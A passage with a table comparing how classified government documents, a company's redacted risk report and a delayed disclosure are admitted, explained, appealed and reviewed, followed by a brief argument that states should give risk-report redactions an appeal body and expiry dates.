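| Admitted? | Not always; an agency may refuse to confirm that it exists | Yes for redactions, no for other omissions | Yes, but only after months of silence |
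| Explained? | Officials must record a reason, which outsiders may never see | Yes, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows | In general terms, but not for the cost of an attack |
| Itemised? | Usually only if somebody sues | Yes for redactions | No |
| Open to appeal? | Yes, to ISCAP or a court | No public appeal | No public appeal |
| Due for review? | Usually after 10 years, or up to 25 | No date; the company must keep the text for five years | No date announced |

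The classified document has stronger safeguards than the company's report on the last two questions, even though the penalties for leaking it are much harsher. To give risk reports the same safeguards, a state would have to name a body to hear complaints and set a date when each redaction expires unless the company justifies it again.
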